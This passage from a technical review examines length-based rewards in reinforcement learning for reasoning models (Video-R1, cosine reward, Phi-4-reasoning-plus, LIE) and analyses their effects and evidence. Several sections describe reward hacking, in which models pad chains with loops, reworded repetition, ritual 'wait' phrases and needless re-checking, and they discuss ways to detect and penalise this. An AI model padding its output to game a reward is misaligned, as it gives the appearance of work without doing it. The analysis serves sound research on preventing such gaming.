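Suppose two of eight responses are correct, one with 400 tokens and one with 200. Leaving aside the other terms in the reward, they score 1.2 and 1.0, and the six wrong ones score 0. The advantages are +1.93, +1.51 and −0.57, so the short correct answer is still strongly reinforced. If all eight are correct and half are in the band, the advantages are +1 inside the band and −1 outside it, so training discourages the correct answers outside the band. The size of the bonus makes no difference in that case, so the bonus of 0.1 that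 *VidGuard-R1* (2025), a model that detects AI-generated videos, uses with the same band would have the same effect as 0.2.

Feng and colleagues also trained a version without the bonus. Its responses became clearly shorter during reinforcement learning, whereas the full model's grew longer and then stabilised. The version without the bonus also had lower average accuracy over six video benchmarks. The full model averages 56.9% on these with 16 frames per video, but the paper shows the comparison only in a chart, without stating the size of the gap.

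Feng and colleagues speculate that the bonus preserved a deeper style of reasoning. The experiment shows that a length reward can stop chains from shrinking without making them grow indefinitely. However, removing the bonus removes the minimum length, the maximum length and the correctness condition together, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

### Rewarding format and length without an answer key

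Xin and colleagues went further and rewarded length without checking whether the answer was right. Their reward has two parts. A response gets 1 point for the right format, meaning a final answer in a box that contains valid mathematical notation. The second part depends on $x = L/L_{\max}$, the share of the maximum length that the response uses:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x > p \end{cases}$$

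The length reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at $x = p$, then falls to −1 at the limit. The default $p$ is 0.5. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, a response of 500 tokens gets 0.55, one of 1,536 gets 1, and one of 2,500 gets 0.21. A response with the wrong format can't get a total score above zero, whatever its length.

The table gives average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, MATH and the AMC, another American mathematics competition, after training on about 17,000 problems.

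| Model | Untrained | Correctness reward | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

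Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from the format reward. The effect of length is the difference between the last two columns, which ranges from 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average also rose from 14.6% to 18.8% on three benchmarks that the model is unlikely to have seen in training.

A variant of the length reward makes these gains less certain. It replaced the curve with two straight lines that had the same values at zero, at the peak and at the limit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 51.0%, slightly below the format reward alone and 5.8 points below the curved version. Xin and colleagues take this as a sign that the exact shape doesn't matter. But if such similar rewards differ by 5.8 points, either the shape matters a good deal or results vary between runs by as much as the length reward's effect. Some variation is likely, because the models gave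 one answer per question and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test. It is reassuring, though, that the curved version scored between 55.4% and 57.4% at four values of $p$.

The increase in length was also modest. For the first 30 steps, responses got shorter under every reward. They then grew by about 14% with the length term, while under the other two rewards they grew briefly and then shrank again. As in Video-R1, the length term mainly counteracted a tendency towards shorter responses.

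The reward does not distinguish useful extra working from repetition, and two of the paper's examples illustrate the difference. In the first, someone has seven equal bags of coins, finds 53 more coins, and can then divide the total equally among eight bags. The total must exceed 200. The model found that each original bag could hold 5, 13, 21 or 29 coins, and checked the total each time. It rejected 21 because that gives exactly 200, and correctly answered that there were 203 coins at the start. In the second, about two dog walkers' pay, the model wrongly assumed that the ratio of their pay had to stay the same. It got a solution of zero, which the question ruled out, wrote that it would solve the equation again, and repeated the same working.

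The training also did little to extend the range of problems the model could solve. Given 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the untrained 7B model solved 63.3% of them at least once, and the model trained on format and length solved 66.7%, a difference of one problem. Xin and colleagues conclude that the reward helps the model make better use of knowledge it already has, and they expect little benefit for weak base models.

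### Upper limits and correctness conditions

Changing $p$ in Xin and colleagues' formula gives the clearest test of an upper limit. With $p$ at 0.8, the reward peaks at about 2,460 tokens and then falls steeply, and the 7B model had its best average, 57.4%. With $p$ at 1.0, there is no penalty for long responses, and length quickly approached the limit and caused truncation. A reward that falls before the limit can therefore prevent runaway length even without checking the answer, which neither version does. However, the paper gives no accuracy for $p = 1.0$. With $p$ at 0.1 and the peak at about 300 tokens, responses shrank throughout training and accuracy declined after an initial spike, which supports the idea that a model can lose accuracy when its chains become too short.

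Rewarding longer responses only when they are correct can still reduce accuracy if there is no upper limit on the length rewarded. In Chen and colleagues' response selection, the longer response in each pair is always correct and the shorter one always wrong, so training never reinforces a long wrong answer. Accuracy still fell, as more responses were cut off before finishing. The method also discards most of the model's samples, which may have contributed to the drop.

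Zhang and colleagues come closest to isolating the correctness condition. They trained a model with a 3B language component on 5,496 multiple-choice questions about short videos, in three versions. With rewards for format and correctness only, responses became slightly shorter. They then added a capped length reward:

$$R_{\text{length}} = 0.5 \times \min\left(1, \frac{L}{M}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the reasoning and $M$ is the length at which the reward stops rising. Responses grew considerably, but performance did not improve, and some of the added reasoning was meaningless padding despite the cap on the reward.

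In the third version, the length reward for a correct answer stayed the same, but a wrong answer now lost points for being long. A correct response with reasoning of length $M$ still scored 2, while a wrong one scored −1 instead of 1. Responses continued to grow, and Zhang and colleagues report that their quality improved. They give no benchmark scores for the second version, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The change also tripled the gap between right and wrong answers at full length, from 1 point to 3, and some of the benefit may come from that. When every response in a group is correct, the second and third versions give identical rewards, so the incentive to pad correct answers remains. (The next section covers rules that penalise short chains only when the answer is wrong.)

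A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with the earlier calculation about unanimous groups. When they switched to Dr. GRPO, which does not magnify small differences in length, responses became noticeably shorter and performance improved. The model now tended to describe the video without analysing the answer options. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length, so either change could explain the shorter responses.

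Even a cap and a correctness condition together do not guarantee better answers. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Stimuli to Minds*, trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer questions about the emotions and motives in personal stories. Their length reward is

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{q}{\bar{q}}\right) \times \frac{L}{\bar{L}}$$

where $q$ measures how well the words of the answer match those of the reference answer (its F1 score), and $\bar{q}$ and $\bar{L}$ are averages over recent responses. An answer with no matching words earns nothing, and so does a response longer than a set multiple of the average. This cap moves, because it rises whenever the average length rises. The table gives the overall F1 score under each reward.

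| Reward | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality and format | 29.23 | 34.46 | 35.04 |
| With length reward | 28.63 | 34.41 | 35.14 |
| With "short" reward | 29.49 | 35.14 | 35.81 |
| With length reward and repetition penalty | 30.37 | 36.32 | 37.39 |
| With bilateral reward and repetition penalty | 34.97 | 39.98 | 40.38 |

The length reward alone made almost no difference. The "short" reward did slightly better, but this is not evidence for rewarding brevity. As printed, the reward uses the same formula with a minimum length instead of a maximum, so it also rises with length. The printed signs of the repetition penalty would reward repetition, although this is presumably a misprint.

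The best results came from the bilateral reward, a fixed bonus for answers that are better than average and either much shorter or much longer than average. This is almost the reverse of Video-R1's band, which favours moderate lengths. Both rewards limit the bonus to good answers, so part of the benefit could come from the extra weight on accuracy. Testing whether the band itself helps would require giving the same bonus to every correct answer, whatever its length, and comparing the results.

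## Penalising short chains only when the answer is wrong

Some developers penalise short responses only when the answer is wrong, because the model may have stopped reasoning too early. The penalty grows as the wrong response gets shorter. A short correct answer needs no more reasoning, so correct responses gain nothing by being longer. This removes the incentive to pad them, which remained even in the best version of the video model's length reward.

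Research on shortening chains also supports treating correct and wrong answers differently. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares rewarding brevity in all answers with rewarding it only in correct ones. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter responses. The paper explains that when wrong answers also earn the brevity reward, short wrong answers can score about as well as long correct ones. This is a reason not to reward wrong answers for being short, but it does not show that penalising them for it would help.

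### Three reward formulas

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* introduced the cosine reward. For a response of length $L$ with a limit of $L_{\max}$, it is

$$R = r_L + \frac{r_0 - r_L}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at zero length and $r_L$ the reward at the limit. (The formula as printed swaps these two values, but the paper's definitions give this version.) In the main experiments, the reward for a correct answer falls from 2 to 1 as length increases, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the limit gets −10. With a limit of 14,336 tokens, a wrong answer scores −9.88 at 1,000 tokens, −5 at 7,168 and −0.21 at 13,000. A correct answer scores 1.99, 1.50 and 1.02 at the same lengths.

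Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, describe a reward with a narrower range. They used it to train Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.75 + 0.25\cos(\pi\rho_+), & \rho_+ = \dfrac{\max(0,\, L - 25{,}600)}{6{,}144} & \text{if correct} \\[2ex] -0.75 - 0.25\cos(\pi\rho_-), & \rho_- = \min\left(1, \dfrac{L}{3{,}702}\right) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

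A wrong answer scores −1.0 at zero tokens, −0.75 at 1,851 and −0.5 from 3,702 onwards. A correct answer scores 1.0 up to 25,600 tokens and then loses points, down to 0.5 at the limit of 31,744. A response that never finishes scores −0.5, the same as a long wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues' method, Length-Incentivized Exploration (LIE), has no fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues set a target for each response, equal to the starting model's own length plus a margin $\Delta L$:

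$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} -\eta\,(L_{\text{target}} - L) & \text{if wrong and } L < L_{\text{target}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad L_{\text{target}} = L_{\text{ref}} + \Delta L$$

A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses $\eta$ points for each token it falls short of its target length. The coefficient $\eta$ is 0.3/9000, so a wrong answer that is 3,000 tokens short loses 0.1 points. All three methods also penalise repetition, which the next section covers.

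*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys related designs. DAST gives each question a token budget based on its difficulty. A wrong answer scores −1 at zero tokens, −0.55 at half the budget and −0.1 once it reaches the budget. HAPO, by contrast, records the length of earlier solutions to a question and penalises wrong answers only when they are longer than that, on the theory that a short failed attempt may lead to a more concise solution.

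### Why an unsure model learns to write more

A model does not know whether its answer is right when it stops, so what matters in training is the average reward over many attempts. Suppose it has a chance $p$ of being right, and writing more would not change its answer. Under the cosine reward, extra text lowers the score of a correct answer by some amount $x$ and raises the score of a wrong one by $10x$, because the two curves have the same shape but cover ranges of 1 point and 10 points. Writing more therefore raises the average reward whenever

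$$10(1-p) > p, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

A model that gets a question right 95% of the time earns the most reward by stopping early, but one that gets it right half the time earns more by writing until just before the limit, even if the added text is useless. *Demystifying* reports that the cosine reward increased length more when training accuracy was low, as this calculation predicts.

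The Phi-4 and LIE rewards do not penalise correct answers at these lengths. Below 3,702 tokens for Phi-4, or the target length for LIE, writing more raises the expected reward whenever $p$ is under 100%. Above that length, the incentive to write more disappears.

The extra text is hoped to improve the answer, but both rewards also encourage padding, the cosine reward far more strongly. If a model that gets a question right 30% of the time extends its responses from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens without becoming more accurate, its average cosine reward rises by 2.75. To gain as much at 8,000 tokens by reasoning better, it would have to raise its accuracy by 50 percentage points. Under LIE, if both lengths are below the target, the same padding raises the reward by 0.093, equivalent to a gain of about 9 percentage points in accuracy.

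### How normalisation changes the penalty

In GRPO, the effect of the penalty depends on the other responses in the group. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong, and under LIE four reach their target and four are 3,000 tokens short. The short ones score −0.1 and the others score 0. The mean is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1 for the short responses and +1 for the others. As with the length reward, a smaller coefficient would leave these advantages unchanged.

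Now suppose that one of the four responses at the target length is correct. The rewards are 1 for that response, 0 for the three long wrong ones and −0.1 for the four short ones. The mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation 0.353, which gives advantages of about +2.6, −0.2 and −0.5. With a correctness reward alone, they would be +2.65 for the correct response and −0.38 for all seven wrong ones. The penalty hardly changes how strongly training reinforces the correct response. Its main effect is to discourage short wrong responses more than long ones.

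In this mixed group the size of the coefficient does matter. If it were ten times larger, the short responses would each score −1, and the advantages would be +1.98 for the correct response, +0.54 for the long wrong ones and −0.90 for the short wrong ones. Training would then make the long wrong answers more likely. This happens under LIE whenever the penalties in a group add up to more than the points for correct answers. With one correct response and the actual coefficient, the wrong responses would have to be more than 30,000 tokens short in total, but in the example they are 12,000 short.

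*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) similarly observes that slight changes in the strength of a brevity penalty can redirect training. In a group where 15 of 16 responses are correct, for instance, a correct response may get a negative advantage just for being longer than average. The cosine reward can have this effect because it always favours the shorter of two correct answers. LIE gives all correct answers the same score, so a group of eight correct responses produces no update.

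The table shows the rewards for one group of eight responses, without the repetition terms. The correct response and three wrong ones are 4,000 tokens long, and the other four wrong ones are 1,000. The LIE target is 4,000 tokens.

| Reward | Correct, 4,000 tokens | Wrong, 4,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| LIE | +2.62 | −0.21 | −0.50 |
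| Cosine | +2.59 | −0.11 | −0.56 |
| Phi-4 | +2.51 | +0.03 | −0.65 |

The three length-dependent rewards are similar here, but they diverge as wrong answers get longer. If the three longer wrong responses each had 13,000 tokens instead of 4,000, their advantage under the cosine reward would be +0.89, compared with +1.29 for the correct response. The LIE and Phi-4 figures would not change. *Demystifying* used PPO, which doesn't use a group average, so the cosine figures are only a rough guide to what happened in its experiments.

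### The cosine reward on Llama-3.1-8B

The main test of the cosine reward used Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two fine-tuned models whose chains had grown longer than the context window under a plain correctness reward. The researchers trained it on 7,500 MATH questions with each reward, using 8 and 16 responses per question. Under the cosine reward, chain length and training accuracy were more stable, and the model did better on the test benchmarks.

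*Demystifying* shows this comparison only in charts, but it gives figures for the cosine reward combined with a repetition penalty. At the best setting, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.0% on 500 MATH problems and from 20.6% to 26.0% on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 47.3% to 49.7%. The paper gives no plain-reward score for that model because the plain-reward run collapsed.

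This is good evidence that the cosine reward can stabilise training, but not that it can fix short reasoning, because the model already wrote long chains and under the plain reward they grew too long. Of the cosine reward's three parts, only the penalty on short wrong answers encourages length. The other two, the preference for shorter correct answers and the penalty of 10 points at the limit, discourage it and more likely explain the stability. No run tested the three parts separately.

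In another experiment, the researchers made the reward for a correct answer rise with length, from 0 at zero tokens to 10 at the limit, and gave wrong answers 0 at any length. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens scored only 0.12, while one of 13,000 scored 9.79. Even with a repetition penalty, length increased explosively, and performance on the test benchmarks declined because the model became less able to finish within the window. This is a further argument against rewarding correct answers for length, although the same change also removed the penalty for reaching the limit.

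The researchers also compared two less extreme settings. Both kept the range of −10 to 0 for wrong answers, but correct answers earned between 5 and 6 points in one and between 9 and 10 in the other. Chains were longer when correct answers earned less. The researchers interpret this as "trained risk aversion", meaning that a model needs more confidence before stopping if the reward for a correct answer is small relative to the penalty for a wrong one. At 4,000 tokens, a model needs a 58% chance of being right for its average reward to reach zero in the first setting, compared with 46% in the second and 82% with the original range of 1 to 2 points.

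But answering should be compared with continuing to write, not with scoring zero, because a model cannot score zero by declining to answer. The earlier calculation makes that comparison and gives a threshold of 91% for all three settings. The penalty at the limit may explain the difference better. When correct answers near the limit earn 9 points, a response that would have been correct but runs out of room loses the model about 19 points, compared with about 15 when they earn 5. Higher rewards for correct answers therefore make very long chains riskier.

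PPO can discount a reward for tokens far from the end of the response, which also affects accuracy. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a token 5,000 positions before the end gets less than 1% of the final reward. With a factor of 0.99, the reward falls to that level about 500 positions before the end. Accuracy on the MATH problems was 57.8% without discounting the cosine reward, 55.2% at 0.999 and 47.9% at 0.99, which is lower than before reinforcement learning. The model also abandoned approaches more quickly, much like the underthinking that Wang, Liu and colleagues described. The paper suggests that early steps towards a correct answer got too little credit.

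### Ninety steps on Phi-4-reasoning

Abdin and colleagues started from Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft had fine-tuned on long traces from OpenAI's o3-mini. They trained it with GRPO for 90 steps on about 6,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses per problem. In *Sample More to Think Less*, Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) later repeated the run with the same reward and twice the learning rate. The table gives accuracy before and after reinforcement learning in each study.

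| Benchmark | Abdin and colleagues | Shrivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.6% → 81.3% | 72.2% → 77.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.1% → 78.0% | 64.2% → 72.4% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 76.6% → 81.9% | 84.7% → 86.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 67.1% → 69.3% | 67.0% → 67.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 53.8% → 53.1% | 57.7% → 56.7% |

The AIME 2025 gain in the original run is more reliable than the AIME 2024 gain. Abdin and colleagues chose the 90-step version because it scored best on AIME 2024, which tends to exaggerate the gain on that test. The 2025 problems came out after they had finalised the training data, and the score is an average over 50 attempts at the full test. Even so, the AIME 2025 gain was only a little over half as large in the repeat run.

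Neither study includes a comparison run that uses the same problems but rewards only correctness, so the gains could come entirely from rewarding correct answers rather than from the length term.

The response lengths also give reason to doubt that the penalty on short wrong answers had much effect. Shrivastava and colleagues report that responses grew from about 4,000 tokens to 14,000 in 100 steps. The penalty applies only below 3,702 tokens, and correct answers start to lose points only at 25,600. Between those lengths, a right answer scores 1.0 and a wrong one −0.5, regardless of length. The penalty may have lengthened the shortest responses early in training, but it can't directly explain why the average rose by another 10,000 tokens.

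Abdin and colleagues do credit their reward design for making wrong answers lengthen faster than correct ones. The same objection applies once wrong answers exceed 3,702 tokens. Shrivastava and colleagues instead suspect the loss, which they say gave every token equal weight across responses. This weighting strengthens the reinforcement of long correct chains in a model that already writes at length. But the formula that Abdin and colleagues print divides by response length, so the two accounts differ on which loss the original run used.

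Much of the growth in length was unnecessary, whatever caused it. Shrivastava and colleagues left the reward unchanged but sampled up to 24 responses per question and trained on only some of them. Training on the four shortest cut the added length by 58%, and average accuracy over the five benchmarks was 72.3%, compared with 72.1% for the repeat run. Training on the eight of 16 responses with the most reward per token cut the added length by about 80%, with an accuracy of 71.7%. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

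They also compared right and wrong responses to the same question, which removes the effect of difficulty. Longer responses were more likely to be wrong on 72% of the AIME 2025 questions that Phi-4-reasoning-plus sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. On tasks such as calendar planning and mazes, Abdin and colleagues found that the trained model wrote longer chains but was no more accurate.

### LIE on models that start with short chains

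Wang and colleagues provide the most direct test, because they began with base models and ran each algorithm with and without LIE. They limited responses to 8,192 tokens in training and about 32,000 in testing, which left room for chains to grow. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and on three broader tests of science and general knowledge.

| Model and algorithm | Mathematics, without → with LIE | Broader tests, without → with LIE |
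|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, GSPO | 30.6% → 38.2% | 49.5% → 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GSPO | 49.4% → 53.8% | 66.1% → 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSPO | 56.3% → 58.8% | 70.5% → 73.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | 43.6% → 46.9% | 63.0% → 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO with looser update limit | 49.9% → 52.6% | 66.1% → 66.1% |

The mathematics average rose in every row. It also rose for an already post-trained Qwen3-4B model (68.2% to 70.2%) and for a small Llama-based model (22.6% to 25.6%). Each figure seems to come from one training run, so the consistency is more persuasive than any single result. The gain shrinks from 7.6 to 2.5 percentage points as the Qwen3 base models get larger, so the benefit for much larger models is uncertain.

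A few scores on individual benchmarks fell. The largest drop was with plain GRPO, from 18.7% to 16.4% on the 2025 AIME, although accuracy rose on the other four mathematics benchmarks. The model attempted each of the test's 30 problems 32 times, so the drop is about 22 answers out of 960, which could plausibly be due to chance. With GSPO, accuracy on the same test rose from 20.5% to 26.7%, which is harder to attribute to chance in sampling the answers.

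The second training stage, with its higher token limit, raised the GSPO model's mathematics average to 56.3%. The largest gain was on the AMC, from 66.2% to 71.7%, while the 2025 AIME score rose by only 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues do not report results for a model given the same second stage without LIE, so these gains are not clear evidence that the length term helps.

A margin $\Delta L$ of 100 or 500 tokens gave steady growth in length and accuracy. With a margin of 8,000, the model could not reason usefully at the length the reward required and fell into repetitive loops. When $\Delta L$ is 100, a response escapes the penalty once it is 100 tokens longer than the starting model's, so any growth beyond that must come from the rest of the training.

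The longer responses also seem to contain somewhat deeper reasoning. Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 to count reasoning behaviours in the responses, and instances of backtracking rose from 103 to 121. They also used it to map the steps in 40 responses to AIME problems. On average, the longest path through the steps grew from 13.8 to 14.75, and the number of branches grew from 2.15 to 2.30. Path length and branching each rose by only about 7%, and longer responses have room for more steps of every kind, whether or not those steps are useful.

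Length alone would be weaker evidence. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) reports that its own length incentive made wrong responses longer on four benchmarks, and interprets this as deeper reasoning under uncertainty, but those responses were still wrong. Wang and colleagues give a more informative example from an AIME problem. The model trained without LIE followed a single derivation to the incorrect answer 324. The model trained with LIE tried a second approach, checked its work, found a calculation error and reached the correct answer, 540.

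## How length incentives produce padding, and ways to prevent it

A length incentive rewards tokens whether or not they help the model reach or check the answer. Tokens that do neither are padding, and on a hard question, adding them is usually the easiest way for a model to raise its reward.

### Why padding is cheaper than better reasoning

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a question and writes eight responses to it. All eight will be wrong about 92% of the time. When they are, a correctness reward gives no training signal, but a reward that penalises short wrong answers still ranks the responses by length. The model may have made some of them longer by restating a step or doing the same sum twice. Training then makes that repetition more likely, and each further repeat raises the reward again.

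The reward rises gradually as the model adds padding, but not as its reasoning improves. Half of a correct derivation scores no better than nonsense of the same length, so training can reinforce good reasoning only after the model reaches the right answer by chance. At a 1% success rate, this takes about 100 attempts on average, whereas copying a paragraph increases the length reward every time.

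*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation. A reward compresses many qualities of a response into one number, so a good response and a superficially similar one can earn the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce. The survey describes work by Singhal and colleagues on reward models trained on human preferences. Raters tended to prefer longer responses, so the language models learned to add repetition and empty phrases, and much of the measured improvement came from length. The general explanation could fit almost any failure after the fact, so the experiments are better evidence.

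### Repetition on hard questions

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* reports the clearest case of padding. After enough training with the cosine reward, Llama-3.1-8B lengthened its chains on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

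The repetition was worse when training accuracy was low, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that a model gains more from useless text the less often it is right. The incentive to pad is therefore strongest on questions the model usually gets wrong, which are also the questions where a developer is most likely to want longer reasoning.

### Longer answers without more thinking

Padding can also build up outside the reasoning. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 base models to write thinking and final answers in separate sections. The training data combined about 304,000 mathematics and science questions with checkable answers and about 36,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations. For the chatbot prompts, a reward model graded each response from −5 to 5.

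On these conversations, the 8B model's answers grew rapidly while its thinking stayed about the same length. The reward had no explicit length term, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the growth to the reward model's tendency to score long responses higher. Anyone looking only at total token counts could have mistaken the longer answers for longer reasoning.

Their remedy penalises answers that are much longer than the thinking. If $y$ is the length of the answer minus the length of the thinking, the penalty is

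$$R_{\text{think}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y \le 512 \\[1ex] -\dfrac{y - 512}{1{,}536} & \text{if } 512 < y \le 2{,}048 \\[1ex] -1 & \text{if } y > 2{,}048 \end{cases}$$

A second term penalises answers longer than 1,024 tokens, and both terms have a weight of 2. With these penalties, the thinking and the answers grew longer together, but the answers were shorter than before.

The penalty still allows padding in the thinking section. A response with 300 tokens of thinking and a 2,500-token answer loses 2 points under the formula above. The model can recover them by shortening the answer or by adding 1,688 tokens of any kind to the thinking section. Zeng and colleagues compare lengths, but not benchmark scores, with and without the penalties, so it is unclear how much of the added thinking was useful.

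Another run used the conversations alone and kept the penalties. Both sections began to grow abnormally after about 50 steps, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150. Growth was gradual in the mixed run, so the questions with checkable answers seem to have prevented much of the padding.

### Kinds of padding and how to detect them

Padding takes at least four forms:

- In a verbatim loop, the model copies the same passage again and again.
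- In reworded repetition, it makes the same point in different words.
- In needless re-checking, it repeats a calculation that it has already confirmed.
- Ritual phrases such as "wait" or "let me double-check" suggest reflection, but no reflection follows. (The keyword reward described earlier pays for such phrases directly.)

One response in *Demystifying* combines two of these. The problem was about a quadratic $p$ for which $p(p(x)) = x$ has four real solutions. The model began four paragraphs in a row with "wait" or "alternatively" and did not follow up any of the ideas in them. In the last one it proposed finding the roots of $p(p(x)) - x = 0$, which is the original equation rearranged.

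The simplest automatic measure of repetition is the share of distinct n-grams, which is the number of different sequences of $n$ tokens divided by the total number of such sequences. Suppose a model writes 2,000 tokens without repeating itself, then copies the last 100 tokens 19 more times, for a total of 3,900 tokens. With $n = 10$, the share of distinct sequences falls from 100% to about 51%. If the model had reworded the passage each time, the share could have stayed near 100%.

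The completion rate is the share of responses that finish within the context window. It falls when a model repeats itself until it fills the window, but it does not detect padding that ends before the limit. The cosine reward encourages such padding because a wrong answer gets its highest score when it ends just before the limit.

Tokens per correct answer is the total number of tokens divided by the number of correct answers. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and uses 5,000 tokens per question, it uses 10,000 tokens per correct answer. If training raises this to 52 correct answers and 8,000 tokens per question, the figure rises to about 15,400. Any kind of padding increases this figure, but so does long, useful reasoning that a model needs to solve a few more hard problems.

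A deletion test is more direct. The researcher removes the suspected padding, has the model answer from the rest of the chain, and sees whether accuracy falls. The test requires many responses, especially when the suspected padding is re-checking, because a check that finds no error in one response may find one in another. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a related method called FUR, which erases the information in a reasoning step from the model's weights and tests whether the prediction changes.

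| Kind of padding | Share of distinct n-grams | Completion rate | Tokens per correct answer | Deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | Detects it | Only if the loop reaches the limit | Rises | Detects it |
| Reworded repetition | Usually misses it | Only if it reaches the limit | Rises | Detects it |
| Needless re-checking | Usually misses it | Only if it reaches the limit | Rises | Detects it over many responses |
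| Ritual phrases | Changes little | Changes little | Changes little | Detects them |

Counting words such as "alternatively" is less reliable than any of these. In *Demystifying*, the word became less common as the model began to repeat itself, but more common in the run where heavy discounting of the correctness reward lowered accuracy. In a third experiment, reinforcement learning on the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised accuracy on MATH from 52.0% to 77.4%, with no significant increase in "wait", "recheck" or "alternatively".

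### Penalising each repeated token

*Demystifying* reduced repetition with a penalty on individual tokens. The algorithm moves through the response and records every sequence of 40 tokens. When a sequence has already appeared, each of its tokens gets a reward of −0.05. In the example above, the original passage is not penalised, but the 19 copies contain 1,900 tokens, so their penalties add up to −95.

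The researchers gave this penalty its own discount factor, $\gamma_p$, separate from the cosine reward's $\gamma_c$. In PPO, the advantage of token $t$ is then

$$A_t = \sum_{l} \left(\gamma_c^{\,l}\, c_{t+l} + \gamma_p^{\,l}\, p_{t+l}\right) - V_t$$

Here $c$ is the cosine reward, $p$ is the repetition penalty, and $V_t$ is the second network's estimate of the remaining total. If $\gamma_p$ is 1, every token before the loop receives the full −95, including tokens in sound reasoning thousands of positions earlier. If $\gamma_p$ is 0.99, the first copied token receives about −5, and a token 500 positions before the loop receives only −0.03. Discounting therefore concentrates the penalty on the repeated text and the tokens shortly before it.

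The table gives accuracy for different values of $\gamma_p$, with no discount on the cosine reward. MMLU-Pro is a set of exam questions from many subjects.

| Setting | MATH | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| $\gamma_p = 1$ | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| $\gamma_p = 0.999$ | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
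| $\gamma_p = 0.99$ | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |

A mild discount gave the best result on three of the four tests. The stronger discount beat no discount only on MATH, so the evidence for making the penalty highly local is mixed. The evidence for having a penalty at all is stronger. In a separate comparison, adding the penalty improved performance on the test benchmarks and shortened the chains, so at least some of the text it removed was useless.

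### Penalising the whole response

Microsoft's reward for Phi-4-reasoning-plus instead lowers the score of the whole response, using sequences of five words:

$$R_{\text{rep}} = -\max\left(\frac{\text{number of 5-grams with a count above 5}}{\text{number of 5-grams}},\; \frac{\text{highest such count}}{\text{number of words}/5}\right)$$

The first fraction measures how much of the response consists of frequently repeated text. The second is sensitive to a single phrase that dominates the response. The total reward is 8/13 of the length-dependent accuracy reward plus 1/13 of this penalty, so repetition has little weight.

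The redundancy term in LIE, the method of Wang and colleagues, is all or nothing. A response loses 0.6 points if any sequence of ten tokens appears more than ten times. (This is the evident intention. The printed formula would apply the penalty only if *every* sequence did so, and the total reward as printed multiplies the penalty by 0.6 a second time, which would make it 0.36.)

The table compares the three penalties on the earlier example, in which a model extends a wrong answer from 2,000 to 3,900 tokens by copying a passage until it appears 20 times. It shows what the model gains from the extra length and what it loses for repetition. The Phi-4 figures count each token as a word, and the LIE figures assume a target of at least 3,900 tokens.

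| Reward | Gain from length | Repetition penalty | Appearances allowed without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, $\gamma_p = 0.99$ | +1.25 | −5.00 | 1 |
| Phi-4 | +0.13 | −0.04 | 5 |
| LIE | +0.06 | −0.60 | 10 |

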